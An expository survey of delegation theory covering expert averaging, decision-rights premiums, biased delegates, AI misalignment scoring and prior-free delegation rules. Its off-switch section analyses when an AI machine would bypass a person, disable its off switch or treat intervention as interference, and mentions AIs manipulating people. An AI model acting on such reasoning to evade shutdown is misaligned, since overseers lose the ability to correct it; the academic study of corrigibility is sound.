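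Weatherson describes a result by Dmitri Gallow that limits how a principal can average the probabilities of experts who disagree. If she reflects each of two experts and thinks they may disagree, she can't consistently plan to settle every disagreement with a fixed weighted average. Snow Zhang proved that if the experts have only finitely many possible probabilities, the principal can't even plan always to adopt a probability strictly between theirs.

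Weatherson shows that the principal can do so if the possible probabilities are unlimited. In his model, the question is whether three random numbers add up to more than zero. One expert knows the first number and the other knows the sum of the first two, so the second is better informed, but the principal can't tell which expert is which. When they disagree, she ends up between them, usually much closer to the more extreme opinion, because extra information tends to push probabilities away from 50%. If one says 75% and the other 55%, for example, the first is probably better informed and should get more weight.

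### What people pay to keep control

People often make a decision themselves even when they expect someone else to make a better one. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people give up by doing so. In their experiment, a principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to an agent whose interests partly conflicted with hers. More effort made success more likely but cost more. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to delegate.

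Her answer identified two gambles that she treated as equally good, one in which she kept control and one in which she gave it up. In a second part of the experiment, subjects put a cash value on each gamble with no decision attached. If they had cared only about the money, the two values should have matched. On average, they valued the delegation gamble about 16.7% more, so they had been willing to give up roughly that much to stay in charge. Because the method compares two valuations by the same person, an ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the gap.

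A premium of this size would require a noticeably more accurate delegate. If the utilities in the running example were sums of money, a principal who wanted a 16.7% premium over the default would need delegation to be worth about 46.7. At p = 0.3, the delegate would then need an accuracy of about 0.75 instead of 0.61.

The premium isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who enjoys making her own choices can count that enjoyment as part of the outcome, and the utilities should then include it. This defence is weaker for a trustee or an official, since she enjoys the control while other people live with the worse results. It also doesn't apply to a principal who thinks she is being cautious. If she turns down a delegate who is better than the default under every prior, uncertainty about the state cannot be her reason.

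Studies of AI assistants have found a similar preference. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, users preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate that would act for them, even though they stood to gain financially from delegating. Those who chose the adviser mentioned being in control, while those who preferred the delegate mentioned the mental effort it saved. The researchers suggest, as an after-the-fact interpretation, that giving up the decision entirely may feel like a loss of autonomy. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted an AI system to do much of a task while they supervised it or made the final decision. In the running example, the principal loses nothing by keeping the final decision if she follows the reports whenever she should, but she gets worse results if she uses it to overrule a delegate who is right more often than she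 is.

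## Delegates with uncertain competence and different aims

A delegate who shares the principal's aims can fail her only by being wrong, but one with different aims can also fail her when he is right about the facts. Suppose the delegate in the running example gets a commission whenever he takes the alternative. The commission adds b to the alternative's value to him and nothing to its value to her, so b measures his bias. The chance of the good state is 0.5, and he observes the state with 80% accuracy.

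After he observes the good state, the alternative is worth 80 to her and 80 + b to him. After he observes the bad state, it is worth 20 to her and 20 + b to him. A negative b means that he dislikes the alternative, perhaps because it is more work. The default is worth 40 to both. If b is between −40 and 20, he chooses as she would, so his bias does not hurt her and delegating is worth 60 to her. If b is above 20, he always takes the alternative and she gets 50, as she would by taking it herself. If b is below −40, he always keeps the default and she gets 40.

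She may not know his bias. If she thinks there is a chance r that he will always keep the default, delegating is worth 60 − 20r, which is more than 50 if r is below a half. A hostile delegate, who takes the alternative only when he observes the bad state, would leave her with 30, so she should delegate only if the chance of hostility is below a third. A hostile delegate does more harm the more competent he is. If his observations were always correct, he would leave her with 20, compared with 70 from an equally competent loyal delegate.

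### Delegating every decision or only some

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when an AI system's aims are close enough to a person's to justify delegating to it. They consider the delegate's accuracy, how well its values align with those of the person delegating (the principal), and its reach, meaning the decisions it would face and the options it would have. If the principal and the delegate have the same aims and reach, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the delegate.

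When their aims may differ, the condition is stricter. If she would prefer option a to option b after learning exactly what he believes and wants, he must also prefer a to b. This must hold for every pair of options and every set of beliefs and aims she thinks he might have.

The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to make some decision unsafe to delegate. Suppose that, given one possible set of beliefs and aims, the delegate would pick b where the person delegating would prefer a. Now imagine a decision in which a and b give different results only if he has those beliefs and aims. Delegating this decision can only make her worse off, so she should choose a herself. The proof assumes that options whose results depend on his beliefs and aims in this way are available, that he is certain of his own beliefs and aims, and that he might choose either of two options he likes equally.

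In the running example, a bias of 10 is harmless when the default is worth 40. If the default were worth 25, the same delegate would take the alternative after observing the bad state, because it would be worth 30 to him but only 20 to the principal. Any positive bias, however small, would lead the delegate to take the alternative over some default worth just above 20, when the principal would prefer the default. A principal who wants to delegate every decision therefore cannot accept any positive bias, while one who delegates only the original decision can accept a bias of up to 20.

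Differences in belief can be harmless for the same reason. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who puts the chance of rain at 50% and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The delegate will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks he is so underconfident that rain is certain if he says 60% and impossible if he says 40%. At a price of 0.9, he would refuse the bet even if he put the chance at 60%, whereas she would want to accept it if she knew that was his forecast. But she would also refuse without the forecast, so she loses nothing by delegating. Delegating is better than deciding alone at prices between 0.4 and 0.6, and equally good at other prices.

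### A score for delegates

A principal often has to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues treat each decision as a gamble that she or the delegate can accept or refuse, with refusal paying 0. They then define three quantities:

- The loss L is the average size of the mistakes, counting both losing gambles accepted and winning gambles refused.
- The gain G is the average size of the winning gambles accepted.
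- The score S is L − G, and a lower score is better.

If the principal and the delegate would face the same gambles, Herrmann and colleagues compare only their losses, which gives the right answer. Let W be the average payoff from perfect choices and V the average payoff from the choices actually made. Each mistake reduces the payoff by its size, so the average loss is L = W − V. Since W is the same for both, the one with the smaller loss has the higher average payoff.

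If the delegate has access to different gambles, W also differs, and the comparison uses scores instead. V alone would be enough for this comparison, but the score does not recover it. The score is the loss minus the gain, which equals W − V − G. Since W − G is the average value of the winning gambles refused, the score penalises these refusals twice, once through a lower V and again through the W − G term. It can therefore favour the wrong person, even when both face the same gambles.

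In the running example, leaving the default is a gamble that gains 60 or loses 40. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the delegate is unbiased and 70% accurate:

| Choice | Average payoff above the default | Loss | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the alternative | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Delegate | 15 | 15 | 21 | −6 |

Delegating has the higher payoff and the smaller loss, but the worse score.

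### Checking the examples

Herrmann and colleagues apply the score to three examples with a principal called Alice and a delegate called Bob. Average payoffs support their verdict in the first and third examples but not in the second.

| Example | Alice decides alone | Alice delegates | Verdict from the score | Verdict from average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's bias varies | 2 | 1.92 | Decide alone | Decide alone |
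| Bob weighs money differently and charges $50 | 0 | −2.1 or −27.1 | Delegate | Decide alone |
| Bob has wider reach | 0.67 | 1.9 | Delegate | Delegate |

In the first example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If Alice decides for herself, she always opens it and averages 2. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold, but he also gets either a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3 for opening it, with equal probability. With the bonus, he always opens the box, so his information makes no difference and Alice still averages 2. With the penalty, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, and Alice averages 1.83. If Bob had neither the bonus nor the penalty, Alice would average 2.33 by delegating, so his information raises her average by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42.

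The published scores are −2 for Alice and −0.92 for Bob. The extended version of the paper lists Bob's twelve equally likely cases, but the total for his gain omits two of them. Including them changes his score to −1.83. Alice should still decide for herself, but the margin is much smaller.

In the second example, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. It is worth −$12.50 on average, so Alice alone would leave it closed and get 0. Bob can again rule out one value, but he values each gain or loss at the square root of its size, and Alice pays him $50. Before the fee, delegating earns her an average of $22.90. If she pays only when Bob opens the box, as in the table of cases, her average is −$2.10. If she pays him every time, which seems to be what "fixed fee" means, it is −$27.10. Either way, she would do better to leave the box closed and not hire Bob.

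In the published version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that she should delegate, because Bob's score of −58.3 is lower than her −12.5. In this example and the first, they also count correctly refused losses as gains, which their definition does not. Calculated this way, the score equals A − 2V, where A is the average payoff from accepting every gamble. It ranks people correctly when they face the same gambles, but a fee changes the gambles. Charging $50 for each opening lowers A by 50 and, because Bob opens the box half the time, lowers V by 25. These changes cancel, so Bob's score is −58.3 with or without the fee. An appendix to the extended version gives different scores, −33.3 for Bob and 62.5 for Alice, but hers contains an arithmetic error, and correcting it gives −12.5 again.

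The square root shrinks the $400 loss more than it shrinks the gains, so Bob's aversion to risk does not protect Alice from that loss, although they also say it does. A loss of $400 counts as 20 to Bob, while gains of $100 and $225 count as 10 and 15. So when he has ruled out 25, he opens a box that loses Alice $25 on average. A delegate with the same information and her values would have left it closed and earned her about $29.20 before any fee.

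In the third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach. Alice faces one of three boxes at random, while Bob faces one of five, and his two extra boxes never lose money. Delegating gains her 1.23 on average, so she would still benefit after paying him any smaller fee. Herrmann and colleagues note that even a hostile delegate would be worth using if his worst option were better for her than her best one. But wider reach can also do harm. An AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways its user cannot, or may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that the user would never face.

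The error in the second example does not undermine the claim that a delegate with different values can be worth using, since Bob is worth using when there is no fee. But a principal applying the framework should ignore the score and compare average payoffs, including any fee.

### The off-switch game

An AI system may also have to decide whether to let a person overrule it, which would make the person the delegate. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine has the same objective as the person but has only an uncertain estimate of how good the action would be for her. Switching off is worth 0.

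Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to her is worth 5, because she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −8. If she judges correctly with probability r in either case, deferring is worth

½ · 10r − ½ · 8(1 − r) = 9r − 4

This is more than 1 when r is above 5/9, so the machine should defer to anyone who is right more than about 56% of the time.

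Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and does strictly better if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The argument is the same as for free information, since the person's decision shows whether the action is worth more than 0, the value of switching off. If a random event such as lightning triggered the off switch, waiting would be no better than the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

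The person needs to be more reliable when the machine is more confident:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 56% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 92% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 99.2% |

A machine that is certain an action is good will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise warns that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions share trading in milliseconds, where people cannot process the data fast enough to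 decide well.

A person's average accuracy is not all that matters, because she may make most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person with a function π(U), the probability that she allows an action worth U, which rises smoothly with U. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its next best option is

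Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions depend on U, and it is larger when the machine is less certain. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random.

A designer could make a machine more willing to defer by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports, but it would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct.

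### Why a machine might not defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two objections, the first of which is that a machine might not value learning. Deferring to an infallible person is at least as good as acting in every state, so this objection matters only if the person can make mistakes. People do make mistakes, so whether the machine defers can depend on its decision rule. Suppose the machine's estimate of the person's accuracy ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. A machine that maximises expected utility and averages this range to 0.7 values deferring at 2.3, so it defers. A maxmin machine uses the worst case, in which deferring is worth only 0.5, so it bypasses the person and acts at once for 1.

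Neth's second objection is that even a machine that values learning might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The 5/9 threshold partly answers this by showing that deferring does not always require certainty. Suppose the machine thinks the person's response either reflects her preferences perfectly or is no better than a coin toss. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, the machine should defer unless the chance of a coin toss is above 8/9. But if the machine is 90% sure that the action is good, it should act without her once that chance exceeds about 16%. The objection is therefore strongest for confident machines, which are also the ones people would find hardest to correct.

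The result also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only by letting her use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source of information, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. If the other source were perfect, this plan would be worth 5 in the example, more than deferring to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

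The argument also does not apply to a machine that treats its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that such a machine treats human intervention as interference rather than as evidence about whether the goal is right. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took another approach in 2016, showing that repeated interruptions do not distort what some learning algorithms learn. *The Veto Variable* notes that this guarantee covers only particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training.

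### When overconfidence helps

An overconfident delegate can be better than one who judges his evidence correctly, if his aims make him respond too little to what he learns. Suppose the delegate in the running example has a bias of −50. After observing the good state, he puts its probability at 80%, so the alternative is worth 30 to him. He keeps the default, as he does after observing the bad state, so delegating is worth only 40. If he wrongly considered his observations infallible, the alternative would be worth 50 to him after a good observation. He would then take it, and would still keep the default after a bad observation. His overconfidence would offset his reluctance, and delegating would be worth 60.

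Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, develops this idea for firms. An employee receives a private signal about the state of the world and chooses a number, such as a subordinate's bonus. The firm and the employee each have their own ideal number for each state, and the firm's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the chosen number. They agree on how often each state and each signal occurs, but may disagree on how much a signal reveals about the state.

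In one of Espitia's examples, the firm's ideal is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the signal is correct 80% of the time. The employee's ideals are 3 and 6.33, so he wants to respond to the state only a third as much as the firm does.

| Who decides | Number after the low signal | Number after the high signal | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, without the signal | 5 | 5 | 25 |
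| An employee who ignores the signal | 4.67 | 4.67 | 25.11 |
| An employee who judges the signal correctly | 3.67 | 5.67 | 20.11 |
| An employee who thinks the signal is infallible | 3 | 6.33 | 17.89 |
| The firm, if it could see the signal | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The firm does best with the most overconfident employee, because his numbers are closest to those it would choose if it could see the signal. It should not delegate to someone who ignores the signal, since it could ignore the signal itself and avoid his bias. But it gains from delegating to anyone who thinks the signal is more than about 50.6% accurate.

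Espitia proves that, with two states and two signals, the firm prefers an overconfident employee if his ideal varies less between the states than its own does, and an underconfident one if his ideal varies more. If the gap between their ideals is the same in both states, it prefers an employee who judges the signal correctly. A manager who is reluctant to punish poor performance but agrees with the firm about rewarding good performance responds too little, so the firm would prefer him overconfident. A safety manager at a nuclear plant who agrees with the director when risks are high but does too little when they are low responds too much, so the director would prefer him underconfident.

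These results assume that the firm knows the employee's aims and how confident he is. If it is wrong about his aims, overconfidence can make his choices worse. In the running example, a delegate with a bias of −10 would already choose as the principal wants, so overconfidence could not improve his choices. If the default were worth a little more than 80, overconfidence could lead him to give it up when he should keep it, as it can with an unbiased delegate.

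### Learning about a delegate by using him

The principal may be able to learn a delegate's competence from his record. In the running example, delegating beats the default at every plausible p if his accuracy is above about 0.61. To reject the hypothesis that his accuracy is 0.61 or less at the 5% level, she would need a record of 20 observations to show him right at least 17 times. A delegate with a true accuracy of 0.8 would manage this only 41% of the time, so she would usually turn down someone she ought to use.

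She can also learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with her own. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem with two options, deciding alone and delegating. In simulations, a standard bandit algorithm settled on the better option as long as payoffs did not vary much. They warn that trial and error is less useful when stakes are high, because a single mistake may do too much harm.

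A delegate's competence can also vary from task to task, so a good average record can mislead. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies AI systems that answer one question correctly and a similar one confidently but wrongly. In the model, the system has the correct answers at scattered points along a line of possible questions and estimates the answers in between. Its error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a wide gap.

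Users meet the wide gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the longer one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, the bridge would pass a test that averages the spans, but a user who cannot see the spans should stay off it. A user who can see them could use the short span and avoid the long one. Similarly, a system that is not worth using for every question may still be valuable to someone who knows where it is reliable.

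Users can acquire this knowledge by testing the system, but a cautious user may never test it where she most needs to. Gans considers someone who delegates a task only if a high estimate of the system's error is still acceptable:

estimated error + a safety margin ≤ largest acceptable error

The margin is larger for tasks she knows less about. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 1 and the margin is two standard deviations. If she estimates the error at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate plus the margin is 1.2, so she does the task herself. If more tests reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the total would be 0.8 and she would delegate. But if she sees the system's results only on tasks she delegates, and she can't learn anything about this task from those results, she will never get the evidence she needs to delegate it.

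Gans calls this an abstention trap. Suppose a user trusts a system with contracts but not with tax questions, and a new version is excellent at tax. If she can't judge its tax work from its contract work, she will keep using it only for contracts and won't benefit from the improvement until she tries it on something new. Gans proves this even for upgrades that never make the system worse at anything, so her caution no longer protects her from a real danger. She can more easily discover improvements on tasks close to those she already delegates, because good results on delegated tasks also raise her confidence in similar ones.

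She can escape the trap by testing the system on tasks outside its usual area and checking the answers before relying on them. Gans shows that if she always tests where she is least certain, her greatest remaining uncertainty eventually falls. It can fall quickly when the tasks are similar, but slowly when they differ in many ways. In the running example, she could keep the default while asking the delegate to report what he observes. If she later learns the state, she can build up a record of his accuracy.

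## Delegation rules that keep a default available

A principal who cannot change a delegate's aims can still limit what he may choose. This hardly helps in the running example, because she has only two options. If a commission leads the delegate to take the alternative regardless of what he observes, she gains nothing from his information whether she permits the alternative or forbids it. Limits work better when the decision is a quantity, such as the size of a budget, because she can permit some amounts and forbid others. Economists call the permitted actions the delegation set. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of how to choose this set in the late 1970s, for principals who cannot pay the delegate to choose well.

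### Limits when the principal has a prior

In the standard model, the delegate observes a state θ between 0 and 1 and then chooses an action a, which is also a number. The principal's ideal action is θ itself. The delegate's ideal is θ + b, where b is his bias. For example, a head office might want to spend θ on a new market while the local manager wants to spend b more. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action and her ideal:

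loss = (a − θ)²

The delegate's loss is the squared distance from his own ideal.

Suppose b is 0.1 and every state is equally likely. Without limits, the delegate always overshoots by 0.1, which gives her a loss of 0.01. She does best to set a cap of 0.9. The cap affects him only in states above 0.8. The average of those states is 0.9, so the cap is the action she would pick if she knew only that the state was above 0.8. Her average loss falls to about 0.0087. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) uses this example, in slightly different units, to illustrate the usual result that the best delegation set is an interval.

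Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the best delegation set is an interval when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, prove that choosing the set at random does not help the principal if losses are quadratic and the prior and the bias meet a regularity condition. They give an example outside these conditions in which a random rule does strictly better.

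These results depend on the prior. In another of Jia's examples, b is again 0.1, but the state is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. If the principal permits only the actions 0.5 and 1, the delegate picks 0.5 in the low state, because it is closer than 1 to his ideal of 0.6, and 1 in the high state, so she loses nothing. With the best cap, he would take 0.6 in the low state, and she would lose 0.005 on average. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) and *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) both give conditions under which the best set of permitted actions has a gap of this kind.

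### Fixed rules without a prior

A head office entering an unfamiliar market may have no basis for a prior. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same model but assumes that the principal knows only the bias, which is between 0 and 1, and the range of possible states. She chooses the rule that minimises her largest regret. Her regret equals her loss, because she would lose nothing if she knew the state, so a maxmin chooser would pick the same rule.

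If the rule does not involve chance, a compromise between full discretion and a fixed action does not help her. If the delegate's choice varies with the state, she must have permitted either an action that is exactly his ideal in some state, which loses her b², or one so high that she loses even more. She can avoid this only by fixing the action in advance. The best fixed action is 0.5, which loses her 0.25 if the state turns out to be 0 or 1. She should therefore permit every action from 0 to 1 if b is at most 0.5, and permit only 0.5 if b is larger. Her largest regret is b² or 0.25, whichever is smaller.

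The principal can lower her largest regret by randomising. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 0.5, where both fixed rules have a largest regret of 0.25. With probability 1/3 the principal fixes the action at 0.25, and with probability 2/3 she lets the delegate choose anything from 0.5 to 1.

| State | Loss if she fixes 0.25 | Loss if he chooses from 0.5 to 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
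| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The fixed action does badly when the state is high, and the interval does badly when the state is low. Mixing them reduces her largest average loss to about 0.19.

### A default, a forbidden band and a random range

He and colleagues prove that the best rule has three parts:

- The principal always permits a default action, a₀.
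- She always forbids a band of actions just above the default.
- She sometimes permits a range of actions above the band, and draws the limits of the range at random.

The default and the largest regret are

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

largest regret = a₀²

and the band runs from a₀ to 2b − a₀.

| Bias | Default | Top of the forbidden band | Largest regret | Largest regret without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
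| 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.166 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.481 | 1.019 | 0.232 | 0.25 |

Randomising helps most at a bias of 0.5, where full discretion and a fixed action are equally bad. With a bias of 0.1 it makes almost no difference.

At a bias of 0.5, the construction works out roughly as follows. In 46% of draws, the delegate may choose only the default of 0.408. In 43%, he may choose the default or anything from a random floor, between 0.592 and 1, up to a ceiling of 1. In the other 11%, he may choose the default or one particular action between 1 and 1.592.

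An action above 1 is more than the principal could ever want, but it can still be better than the default. If the state is 1, her loss is 0.04 from an action of 1.2 and 0.35 from the default. The delegate would also choose 1.2 over the default only in states above about 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for an action of 1.

This is a default in the sense that the delegate can always fall back on it. Unlike the default in the running example, it does not have a known value. She loses nothing if the state is 0.408 but a lot if it is 1.

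### Why the band is needed

With a bias of 0.5, the delegate wants an action of 0.5 even when the state is 0. If the principal permitted 0.45 or 0.5, he would never use the default of 0.408. The band prevents this because its two edges are equally far from 0.5, so at state 0 he has no reason to leave the default. His ideal action rises with the state, and he leaves the default once that ideal passes the halfway point between the default and the floor of the range. If the floor is 0.8, the halfway point is about 0.6, so he leaves in states above about 0.1.

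The principal therefore forbids small departures from the default and permits some large ones. A delegate with this bias would like a small increase in every state, so the principal learns nothing when the delegate chooses one. He and colleagues prove that every optimal rule has the same default and the same band of forbidden actions. Choosing randomly among intervals of permitted actions cannot replace such a rule, because any interval that contains both the default and an action above the band also contains the band.

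The value of the default comes from a trade-off between responding to the state and keeping the action predictable. With squared losses, only the mean μ and the variance τ of the action in each state matter to either party. The principal's regret in state θ is

(μ − θ)² + τ

Under the best rule, the mean is below the delegate's ideal, so he is tempted to act as if the state were higher than it is. She discourages this by making the action more variable in higher states, since he dislikes variance as much as she does. The variance has to rise at the rate

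τ′ = 2(θ + b − μ)μ′

where a prime means the rate of change as the state rises. The faster the mean responds to the state, the more variance she has to add.

If her regret were below its maximum in some state, she could let the mean rise faster there and start from a lower mean at state 0, which would reduce the maximum. At the optimum, regret is therefore the same in every state up to 1 − b. Setting its rate of change to zero gives

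μ′ = (μ − θ) / b

In states above 1 − b, the delegate's ideal action is above 1, the most the principal could ever want, so she holds the mean action constant at 1 − b/2. Working backwards from there gives the mean at state 0, a₀. The action has no variance at that state, so the principal's regret is a₀². With a bias of 0.5, the mean rises from 0.408 at state 0 to 0.75 at state 0.5 and then stays there.

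To show that no rule can do better, He and colleagues construct a prior under which every rule has an average loss of at least a₀². For a bias of 0.5, this prior gives state 0 a probability of about 18% and state 1 about 30%, and spreads the rest over states between 0 and 0.5.

### Approval in two stages

The principal can also carry out the rule in two stages. She first draws the floor of the range and announces it, and the delegate either keeps the default or applies for more discretion. If he applies, she approves with a fixed probability, about 54% at a bias of 0.5. He chooses from the range if she approves and gets the default if she refuses.

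Because a refusal leaves him no worse off than not applying, he applies whenever he would prefer the range to the default, however low the chance of approval. But he has to know the floor before he applies. Otherwise he would compare the default with an average over the possible floors, and his choices would no longer match the original rule.

He and colleagues think their rules resemble the way companies approve investments. Routine spending continues until a project clears a hurdle, and then much larger sums become available. They suggest that rules like theirs could help explain why companies' investment tends to be either very low or quite high, which economists usually attribute to adjustment costs. Their evidence is the resemblance itself and practitioners' accounts of how companies approve projects, neither of which distinguishes their explanation from the usual one.

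### What the principal must know about the bias

So far we have assumed that the principal knows the bias exactly, but she only needs an upper bound. If the bias can be anything from 0 to b, even varying with the state in an unknown way, the rule designed for b is still optimal. Suppose that, from the same delegation set, a delegate with a smaller bias picks x and a delegate with bias b picks a higher action, y. The less biased delegate prefers x even though his ideal action is at least as high as the principal's, so she must prefer x too. A smaller bias therefore never increases her loss.

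This protection can cause the principal substantial losses. At state 0 the delegate always takes the default, so a principal who allows for a bias of 0.5 loses 0.166 there even if he is unbiased. With full discretion, she would lose nothing if he were unbiased. She also has to be right about the direction of the bias. If he wants 0.5 less than she does, his ideal at state 1 is 0.5, so he keeps the default and she loses 0.35.

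The band is unnecessary if the disagreement is small in low states and grows as the state rises. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the delegate's ideal action in state θ is 0.1 + 1.5θ. The principal loses little by letting him choose his ideal action in low states, so the best rule always permits a range of actions from 0.1 up to a random cap.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same authors, covers two more cases. In the first, the delegate's lowest ideal is at least as high as the principal's highest, as happens when the bias is 1 or more. The principal should then fix the action halfway between her own lowest and highest ideals. In the second, a principal delegates several decisions at once and knows nothing about how their states are related. Under certain symmetry conditions, she gains nothing by linking the decisions, for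 instance through a shared budget, and can apply the best rule to each one separately.

### Approving or refusing projects

A delegate may also have power because he decides which options the principal sees. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies a delegate who knows which projects are available and can hide some of them. The principal sees what each proposed project is worth to both of them and chooses one or refuses them all. Refusal is her default, and she knows its value.

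Refusal is worth 40 to her, as in the running example, and projects can be worth anything from 40 to 100 to her and from 0 to 100 to the delegate, who gets nothing if she refuses. Suppose he proposes a project worth 70 to her and 100 to him. If she approves it, he may be hiding another worth 100 to her, in which case her regret is 30. If she refuses it and it is the only project, she gets 40 instead of 70, so her regret is again 30. No deterministic rule can bring her largest regret below 30, and she can achieve 30 by approving every project worth at least 70 to her. Maxmin would not help her choose a rule, because in the worst case the delegate has no project worth more than 40 to her and every rule leaves her with 40.

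If she knows that every project is worth at least 50 to the delegate, she can do better with a two-tier rule. She always approves a project worth at least 80 to her. She approves any other project with probability 50/u, where u is its value to the delegate. For example, she approves a lower-tier project worth 100 to him half the time. Every lower-tier project therefore brings him 50 on average, and an upper-tier project brings him at least as much, so he proposes an upper-tier project if he has one. Her largest regret falls to 20.

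Under this rule, she sometimes refuses projects she would like to have. For example, a project worth 76 to her and 100 to him is much better than the default. But if she always approved it, he would propose it even if he also had a project worth 100 to her and only 50 to him. He would hide the second project, and her regret would be 24. The more a lower-tier project is worth to him, the more often she has to refuse it.

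Random refusals do not help if some projects may be worth nothing to the delegate. The only way to get him to propose one of those would be to refuse his favourite every time, so her largest regret stays at 30. She can halve it by letting him propose several projects at once. Suppose she follows this rule:

- If he proposes only the project worth 70 to her and 100 to him, she approves it half the time.
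- If he also proposes a project worth 100 to her and 0 to him, she chooses each of the two half the time.

The agent gets 50 on average whether or not he reveals the second project, so he has no reason to hide it. The principal averages 55 out of a possible 70 if he has only the first project and 85 out of a possible 100 if he has both, so her regret is 15 in each case. On Guo and Shmaya's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the largest regret falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

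| Least a project can be worth to the delegate | Largest regret without randomising | One proposal, random refusals | Several proposals, randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | About 10 |

Letting the delegate propose several projects helps the principal because it gives her a better fallback than refusal. The general rule is that she promises him exactly what his best single proposal would have brought him, then picks the mixture of projects that is best for her while keeping that promise. Two proposals are enough to reduce her largest regret as much as this rule does, if one is the project he would have proposed alone and the other is her favourite.

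Mark Armstrong and John Vickers studied the same problem in 2010 for a principal with a prior over the number and value of the projects. By Guo and Shmaya's account, they found that a principal who allows one proposal and does not randomise should approve it if its value to her is above a threshold that depends on the prior and on the project's value to the delegate. Guo and Shmaya's own rule for one proposal uses the same threshold for every project. The principal always approves projects above it, and the delegate's payoff affects only how often she refuses projects below it. Armstrong and Vickers also gave examples in which random refusals or several proposals help, and Guo and Shmaya worked out the best rules of both kinds for a principal without a prior.

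In a 2013 model by Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, a principal and her delegate both know how many projects there are, but only the delegate knows what they are worth. He recommends one, and the principal does better if she sometimes chooses a default project instead. He can mislead her about a project's value but cannot hide the project, so the best rules are quite different from those for a delegate who can hide projects.

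### Committing to a random rule

These rules sometimes require the principal to keep the default when she would rather not. Once the delegate has proposed a project worth 76 to her, refusing it leaves her 36 worse off. If he expects her to give in, he will propose only his own favourite. Guo and Shmaya also consider a principal who can commit to refusing everything, but not to choosing the worse of two proposals. She gains nothing from allowing several proposals, because she would always consider only the one she liked best.

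A delegate cannot tell from a single refusal whether the principal followed the stated odds. Guo and Shmaya answer that the principal can build a reputation across many decisions. Observers can compare her record with the stated odds even if the decisions differ too much to give her a prior for the next one.

The illustration comes from a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers, in which an employee knows several ways to save energy at one heater but can propose only one. Projects costing more than $1 million need approval from a corporate committee, and he has noticed that cost-cutting projects seldom get the enthusiastic support needed to win it. He therefore proposes a smaller project, which his division can approve. The example shows that uncertain approval can influence what people propose, but it is weak evidence that companies could commit to drawing lots, because nobody in it does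 so.

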